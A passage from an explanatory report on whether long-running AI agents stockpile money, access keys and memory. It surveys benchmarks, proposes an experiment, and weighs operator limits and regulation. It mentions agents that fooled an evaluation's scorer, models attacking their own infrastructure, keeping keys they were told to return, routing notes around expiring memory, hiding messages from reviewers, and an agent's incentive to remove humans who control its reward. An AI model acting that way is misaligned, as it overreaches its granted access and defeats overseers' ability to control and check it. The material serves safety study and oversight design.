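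| System | Cash after its best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| Best version of a simple fixed strategy | $15.8 million | Not reported |

The stronger agents prepared by writing plans for different possible futures in their notes. Claude Fable 5, for example, calculated how much cash it would have in the final weeks if it lost few, some or many customers. The researchers also asked every agent to predict its cash four weeks ahead. Early in the simulation, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. These results are good evidence that some models can consider consequences several simulated sessions away, at least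 when told to run a business for 500 days.

Cash was the goal the researchers had set, so an agent's saving money isn't evidence of stockpiling. Saving also wasn't a reliable way to succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 cut its spending early and focused on protecting its cash, but its best run still lost more than 90% of the starting balance.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximize their cash over that period. Every model they tested finished with less cash than it started with. They conclude that models are weak at planning even for a near deadline. The result doesn't show whether the agents adjusted their planning horizons, because an agent could lose money either by investing as though it had 500 days or by cutting back sensibly but running the company badly. The experiment also didn't compare agents with and without notes.

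*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, shows that an announced time limit can affect how an agent plans. It tested six models with limits from 1/128 to half of each task's full time limit. The Claude models consistently used a set percentage of whatever limit they had, which suggests that they planned around the time available rather than what the task required. *OWE-Bench* then changed only the time limit stated to Claude Opus 5.5 to isolate this effect.

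More time usually helped. A single attempt at half the full length scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length one, and choosing the better of two half-length attempts recovered only 4.0 of those points. On an aircraft design task, though, some agents worked past their best design and submitted a worse one. These results concern how agents use time within a run, not whether they save anything for the next one. They do suggest that a sentence about the future is enough to change an agent's behaviour, so an experiment on saving is feasible.

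### Role-play, tests and invitations to save

An agent can also collect resources because its situation suggests that it should, most plainly when it is instructed to. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which describes an early set of tests of what agents could do on their own, includes a prompt that gives the agent the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. Such a prompt is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can acquire resources, but an agent that does so is only following instructions. Ordinary business instructions can have a similar but weaker effect. If the camping firm tells its agent to be careful with money, credit left over at the end of the month is a sign that the agent did as it was told.

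A test can still contain hints after the instruction is removed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) puts agents on a grid where every step uses energy and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. The agents get no explicit goal to survive. But language models are trained on many stories and game descriptions in which characters in such a world gather food, and the agents could be gathering energy in imitation of those characters. Rohin Shah has a similar doubt about reported scheming, some of which looks to him like an imitation of science fiction.

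A model may also behave differently if it believes someone is testing it. It could behave better to look safe, which would hide stockpiling, or it could do what it thinks the tester wants to see. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents knew about the evaluation and had read the published paper about it, and much of what they did was an attempt to fool its scorer. Their behaviour is evidence of what these agents do under pressure to pass a test, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do while looking after a website, where there may be no scorer to fool.

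OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. If surroundings can matter that much, a model's rate of stockpiling in a laboratory test may be a poor guide to its rate in a product.

### A test that would isolate the horizon

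A better experiment could simulate the camping firm and use the same model, tools and repairs in every run. The agent's notes would either carry over to later sessions or be deleted at the end of the night, and its instructions would say that 1, 10 or 100 sessions remain, making six conditions. The researchers could stop each run after the first night, because they would be measuring how the prospect of later sessions affects what the agent does that night.

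The agent would have $10 more credit than it needed for the night's repairs. It could spend the $10 on a small improvement to the website or save it in case a later session ran short. If the chance of a shortage and the resulting loss were the same as in the earlier reserve example, saving the money would be the better choice with 100 sessions remaining, but not with 1 or 10. The agent would also receive an administrator key for one of the repairs and a simple way to hand it back. At the end of the night, the researchers would record whether the agent had kept the $10 and whether the key still worked.

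The instructions shouldn't mention thrift, reserves or survival. In a further set of runs, researchers could tell the agent to expect 100 sessions but say that unspent credit expires that night. An agent that plans ahead would then have no reason to save, while one that merely associates long deployments with hoarding might save anyway.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The agent looks ahead | It saves more often with 100 sessions remaining, unless the credit expires |
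| The agent is thrifty by habit | It saves equally often at every length |
| The agent forgets about the key | It keeps the key equally often at every length |
| The agent plays the part of a long-lived AI | It saves more often with 100 sessions remaining, even if the credit expires |

Memory might have less effect than expected, because unspent credit, a working key and the backup script all stay useful without notes. If notes did increase saving, the agent might have saved more because it expected its successor to know what the money was for. The researchers could check this by reading the agent's reasoning, though written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acted.

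Researchers could test whether agents keep things they've been told to give up by adding an instruction to return the key that night. They should place the instruction near the end of the agent's context in some runs and far back in others. If agents kept the key mainly when the instruction was far back, forgetting would be a better explanation than foresight.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If 10% of agents save the $10 when one session remains and 25% save it when 100 remain, researchers need about 100 runs per condition, or 600 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 10% and 15%, they would need nearly 700 runs per condition. With three runs per model, as in *CEO-Bench*, researchers can spot dramatic failures but couldn't detect either difference.

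Testing whether memory strengthens the effect takes more runs than detecting the effect. If the rate rose from 10% to 25% with notes and stayed at 10% without them, the researchers would need about 160 runs per condition to show that notes made the difference. They should also choose their main comparison in advance, because six conditions and two measurements allow many comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. The runs should vary the repairs and wording, since 100 runs of one prompt might show only how the model responds to that prompt.

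The test would have to look like ordinary work, so researchers could build it from real maintenance records. They could also compare agents that mention a possible test with those that don't, although an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it. Even if no agent kept the key in 100 runs, the true rate could be about 3%, and a company with 10,000 such agents could have about 300 that keep their keys.

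## What limits can be put on a long-running agent?

Operators can limit what carries over between sessions before anyone has settled how far ahead agents look. The owner of the camping firm, for example, can make an administrator key expire without knowing why an agent keeps it. Most limits also remove some preparation that the firm would want, so it helps to know which part of the payoff calculation each limit changes. As before, c is the cost, b the benefit per session, s the chance that the deployment continues, w the weight on later sessions, and m the chance that the record is usable.

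| Limit | Term it changes | Preparation the camping firm could lose |
|---|---|---|
| An end date | s, which falls to zero on that date | Hand-over notes for the next agent |
| Memory that expires | m, which falls to zero when the note expires | The warning about tax updates |
| Memory confined to one project | m, for every other project | Lessons from the invoices that would help with the bookings page |
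| Periodic resets | m, and also b for any script or key that the reset removes | The tested procedure for restoring a backup |
| A budget that lapses | b, for saved money | The $120 for the database move |
| Credentials that expire | b, for a kept key | A quick repair if the move causes a fault two nights later |
| Approval for assets meant to outlast the task | c, which now includes the cost of asking | Small improvements that aren't worth a request |

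None of these limits changes w, so an agent that cares about next month will still care about it after the firm shortens its memory, and may look for another way to prepare.

### End dates and expiring memory

An end date can make a reserve not worth its cost while leaving useful maintenance worthwhile. Suppose the firm guarantees the agent exactly 30 more nights. The $10 backup script saves $1 a night, or $30 in total, so it is still worth writing. The $10 reserve of computing time has about a 45% chance of being useful within 30 nights, so its expected saving is about $9.10, less than its cost.

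An end date works only if the agent believes it. If the owner renews the 30-night term nine times out of ten, the deployment lasts 300 nights on average, and the reserve's expected saving rises to about $17.90. An agent that has seen several renewals in its notes could work this out. Replacing the model on the end date also changes little if the new model takes over the notes, the budget and the key.

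An agent that gives no weight to anything after its end date has no reason to write hand-over notes or to avoid a quick fix that will fail the following week. The firm can make the hand-over part of the task, so that what happens after the end date still counts. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for its successor, as the firm wants here, but it also weakens the effect of the end date.

Expiring memory lowers the value of notes but not of scripts. If notes expire after 30 nights, the value of the guide to page failures falls from the earlier $89.10 to about $23.20, which is still more than its $10 cost. If notes expire after seven nights, the guide is worth about $6, so the agent should skip it. The backup script is worth $99 in both cases.

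A short expiry period may therefore lead an agent to rely less on notes and more on scripts and other assets outside its memory, which the owner may find harder to read. The agent could also put its notes where they don't expire, such as in comments in the firm's code. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, since comments are a normal place to explain a repair. The OpenAI agents that left notes in a software service show that agents can use a shared system as memory even if nobody designed it for that.

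Confining memory to one project is a narrower limit and often sacrifices less usefulness. It would stop the owner's preference for cheap office supplies from affecting how many backups the agent keeps. The firm could still let the agent carry over lessons that apply everywhere, such as how to restore a backup, once somebody has checked them.

### Budgets, keys and approvals

Suppose the firm replaces the agent's $300 a month with $75 a week and cancels whatever remains each Sunday. The agent can no longer build up a large balance, but it also can't save $120 for the database move. On Sunday evening, it may have $40 left that it will lose if it doesn't spend it. A $10 rental that brings the firm $3 of benefit, which wasn't worthwhile on Monday, is now worthwhile to the agent because the $10 has no other use.

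The firm loses $7 on that rental if unspent money would otherwise have gone back to the owner. The agent could also spend the expiring money on something that lasts, such as a prepaid machine, and stockpile that instead. The firm could avoid most of this by letting the agent carry over a named sum for a named purpose until a fixed date. The agent would then keep the $120 until the move, and the rest would return to the owner without counting against the agent.

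The most direct way to limit the access an agent keeps is to make its keys expire. If the administrator key worked only on the night of the move, forgetting to return it would do no harm. But if a fault appeared two nights later, the agent would have to wait for the owner to wake up and issue another key. When this happens often, the owner may start issuing keys that last for months, and the agent has more reason to use any other access it can find.

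Ding and colleagues cover several more precise designs. One limits authority by the number of operations instead of by time, since a fast agent can do a lot in an hour. Another, for agents that start other agents, makes a helper's authority lapse within a fixed period after its parent stops running. A third rechecks an approval's conditions at the moment the agent acts. The owner might approve the database move on the 3rd, for example, but the software would refuse to carry it out on the 28th if changes to the database had made the approval out of date.

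Requiring approval for lasting assets adds a cost to each one. If asking takes $1 of the agent's time and the owner agrees four times out of five, as in the earlier example of the reserve, an asset must be worth more than $1.25 after subtracting its own cost to justify a request. The backup script, with a net value of $89, easily meets that threshold, but many small tests and tidied files don't. The owner also has to read the requests, and someone who gets ten a night may soon approve them all without looking.

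The firm can reduce both problems by approving whole categories in advance. The agent could add tests and notes to the code without asking, but it would need approval for accounts, keys, paid rentals and scheduled jobs. Each approved asset would have a named purpose and an expiry date. Reviewing whole runs as well as single actions helps, because an agent can build a stockpile through steps that each look harmless.

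These limits are more reliable when software outside the model enforces them. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even after recalling them. An agent may overspend despite a note limiting it to $300, but a $300 cap on its hosting account will block any payment beyond that amount.

### Memory that people can read, delete and restore

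DeChant proposes four principles for agents' memories of their own past. People should be able to interpret the memories, and users should be able to add and delete them. The memories should be in a format that people can separate from the rest of the system, and agents shouldn't be able to edit them.

The second principle has uses beyond privacy. Users could add records of things the agent never did, including bad examples to discourage it from acting similarly. A company could also give all its agents the same memories to make them more predictable. This requires memories to be separable, so DeChant prefers storing them outside the model to spreading them through its weights. Methods for removing information from weights weren't yet reliable when he wrote.

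DeChant's fourth principle is that an agent should not be able to edit the record of what it has done. An agent rewarded for performance it reports from memory might find it easier to change the memory than to do better work. DeChant acknowledges some tension with his second principle, since a format that users can easily edit may be easy for agents to edit too. The rule also conflicts with the design of many current agents, including the camping firm's agent and the model in *Memory-R2*, which edit their own notes. An automatic log that the agent can read but not alter would satisfy this principle, and the agent could keep a separate working file, but the owner would then have two records to check.

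In work published by Redwood Research, Mallen suggests ways to reduce the risk that bad values could spread through memory. Developers could keep memories readable, reset them, and divide them between independent stores so that a harmful note reaches fewer sessions. They could also repeat their safety tests during a deployment, look for notes that agents refer to unusually often, or ask the model to search its memory for signs of trouble.

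He acknowledges the drawbacks. Readable text may be less useful to an agent than a format that people can't read, and an agent could hide a message in ordinary text anyway. Repeated tests take staff away from the next model. A model that agrees with a harmful note might not report it. He also proposes a reviewer that runs on the same model but can't see the memories, so they can't influence it. At the camping firm, such a reviewer might see the agent rent a $120 machine and have no way to know that the owner had approved the database move. Giving it the approval record, but not the agent's notes, would solve that problem at little risk.

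Researchers have studied deleting and restoring memories less than storing them. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that 66 cover forgetting and 27 offer any way to roll back, meaning to undo changes and their effects. They found none that reported how often recovery succeeds after a memory has gone bad, or what resources it uses. They did find more work on rollback in 2026 than before. These counts depend on which works they collected and how they classified them.

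Deleting a memory is difficult partly because the system may have derived summaries and skills from it. The system can find these only if it recorded where each one came from. Records that nobody can alter make tracing easier, but they also make it impossible to honour a deletion request. Users also may not know what there is to delete. One audit cited in the survey examined 2,050 stored memories from real use and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorization.

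Rolling back an agent's state can do new damage. Suppose the firm discovers a harmful note on Thursday and restores Monday's state. The restored task list still includes renting a test machine, which the agent already did on Tuesday. The agent writes a slightly different request this time, so the hosting company doesn't recognise it as a duplicate and charges the firm twice. The restored state may also contain an approval that the agent has already used. To prevent this, the system has to keep a separate record of payments and other actions it can't undo, and check it after every restore.

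Commercial products let users edit memories or turn them off but offer few other controls, according to the public documentation that Ding and colleagues reviewed. Some also separate project memories from personal ones. The products rarely show where a memory came from or let users undo an external action that a memory influenced.

### Can a memory system keep track of limits?

Ding and colleagues built a pilot test called AOEP-v0, the first version of their Always-On Evaluation Protocol. Like an ordinary memory test, it checks whether an agent remembers the right answer, but it also checks whether the agent has respected deletions, withdrawn permissions and other limits along the way.

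In one test episode, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same entry twice, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for a deletion. The system receives such events one at a time, without being told what the test will check, and then answers neutral questions. A program scores the answers, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

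One score covers duties a system must carry out, such as refusing a task whose permission has lapsed or reporting that two people disagree, and a second covers leaks it must avoid, such as showing a deleted address. A single score would make a system with no memory look better than it is, because such a system can't leak anything. The table gives the results for nine patterns of events.

| System | Duties carried out (of 15) | Leaks avoided (of 41) |
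|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the protocol's rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| All events saved, most recent ones retrieved | 7 | 40 |
| All events in the context window | 7 | 40 |
| All events saved, retrieved by similar meaning | 7 | 40 |
| Facts extracted in the style of the memory tool Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself, in one local setup | 3 | 36 |

The three systems that kept the full text did equally well because they shared the same weakness. They could usually detect when someone had deleted a value, because the deletion appeared in the text. But they had no place to record which permissions were currently valid, so they couldn't reliably report a withdrawn permission or block a task that depended on it. In the setups tested, extracting short facts made this worse because it dropped details about deletions and trust that the full text had kept.

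The pilot is small, and all five memory systems used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model. Other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better at carrying out duties when they had every event in the context window. But nobody has run the test with a current leading model, which might infer much more from the same text. The perfect score came from a program written to follow the rules, so it shows only that a system can pass. Ding and colleagues also haven't tried adding the missing records to one of the weaker systems, which they say is necessary before blaming the design of such memories in general.

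The pattern did hold in three longer episodes based on realistic office and payment tasks, where the rule-based program carried out all nine duties, the full-text systems four, and the Mem0-style system two. The lesson for the camping firm is to keep limits out of the notes file. If the owner approves $120 and then changes her mind, the note of her approval stays in the file unless something removes it, whereas a permission in the hosting account disappears when she withdraws it.

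### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

Operators can choose their own limits, but some researchers want governments to restrict the most dangerous agents before anyone deploys them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers shouldn't be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

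Michael Cohen explained in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that a long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The worry is that an agent that tries to maximize reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it can, because they can withhold the reward. Other long-range goals can create similar incentives.

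The case for a ban instead of a test depends on testing being either dangerous or unreliable. A tester can't safely give a very capable agent a real chance to escape human control, because it might succeed. If the chance is fake, an agent that realises this has a reason to behave well. Cohen accepts that some agents covered by the definition would be harmless or even excellent, but thinks nobody yet knows how to tell which. He would relax the ban as the science improves.

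The weak point is deciding which agents are capable enough to ban. Cohen suggests listing dangerous abilities and estimating how much computing power a developer would need to train an agent that has them. He calls training compute a crude measure and expects the rule to stop some harmless systems. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people because, he argues, they wouldn't use their abilities for radically superhuman activities.

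A rule of this kind could miss a system whose long planning horizon comes from its deployment. The camping firm only adds a task list, a timer and a key to a model that somebody else trained, perhaps on forty-minute repairs. The deployed system might compare plans by their effects next month, but the model's developer could say it never designed a long-term planner. A smaller model would also fall below any high threshold for training compute, however long the firm ran it.

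The ban would miss the camping firm's agent, but this isn't a serious fault, since Cohen and colleagues are concerned with systems that could escape human control, and an agent that handles invoices isn't one. A very capable model trained only on short tasks is a harder case. Its training compute would put it above the threshold, but the ban would apply only if "designed to" covers the memory and standing goals that a customer adds later, as well as the developer's training. A rule could close this gap by applying to the deployed system as well as the model.

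Cohen has also proposed a technical alternative that acts on w. His "boxed" agent cares only about reward within the current episode and works in a sealed room with one person. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent does can affect the outside world while it still cares about the result. He admits this agent would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. The camping firm could ask it for advice about the database but couldn't have it watch the website every night.

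### Rules for models and rules for deployments

The European Union's AI Act also relies on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the model's provider then has extra duties. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have covered new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

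The code's safety and security chapter was drafted on the assumption that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* warns that the threshold may soon fail to identify the right models, though it may have suited the handful above it when the Act passed. Persistence adds another difficulty, because a provider's assessment of how well its model plans ahead may not hold after a customer adds a year of notes, a nightly schedule and a working access key. For any newer law on AI agents, it also matters whether the duties fall only on the company that trains the model or also on whoever keeps the agent running.

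*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating a system's agency directly, separately from its intelligence. It breaks agency down into how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently the system operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Regulators could then limit agency in particular industries and cap it for all systems, and insurers could charge more to cover agents with more agency.

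Their method would read these traits from a model's internal activity and adjust them with "sliders". They haven't yet tested it. The method also works inside the model, but much of the persistence of the camping firm's agent comes from outside it. If the firm set the slider for goal persistence low, the model might give up sooner when a repair failed, but the timer would still start it the next night, and the task list would still include an instruction to try again.

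A rule about running time addresses deployment more directly. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that thresholds for training compute miss agents that get much of their ability from reasoning while they run. Limiting runtime compute wouldn't solve the problem, partly because an agent can store results from one run and use them in another, which makes it unclear where a run ends.

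Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. In the simplest version, an agent may take T consecutive actions if people already know that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Regulators could count actions without observing everything the actions affect. But it takes a great many runs to establish that a serious harm is very rare, and the agent's surroundings may change in the meantime.

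A limit on an always-on agent's actions also needs a rule for when the count resets. Suppose the limit is 1,000 actions and the camping firm's agent takes 40 a night. If the count resets with each session, the agent can run for years without reaching the limit, while its notes and scripts accumulate. If the count carries over, the agent has to stop after 25 nights, and somebody has to decide how thoroughly the owner must review its work before it can continue.
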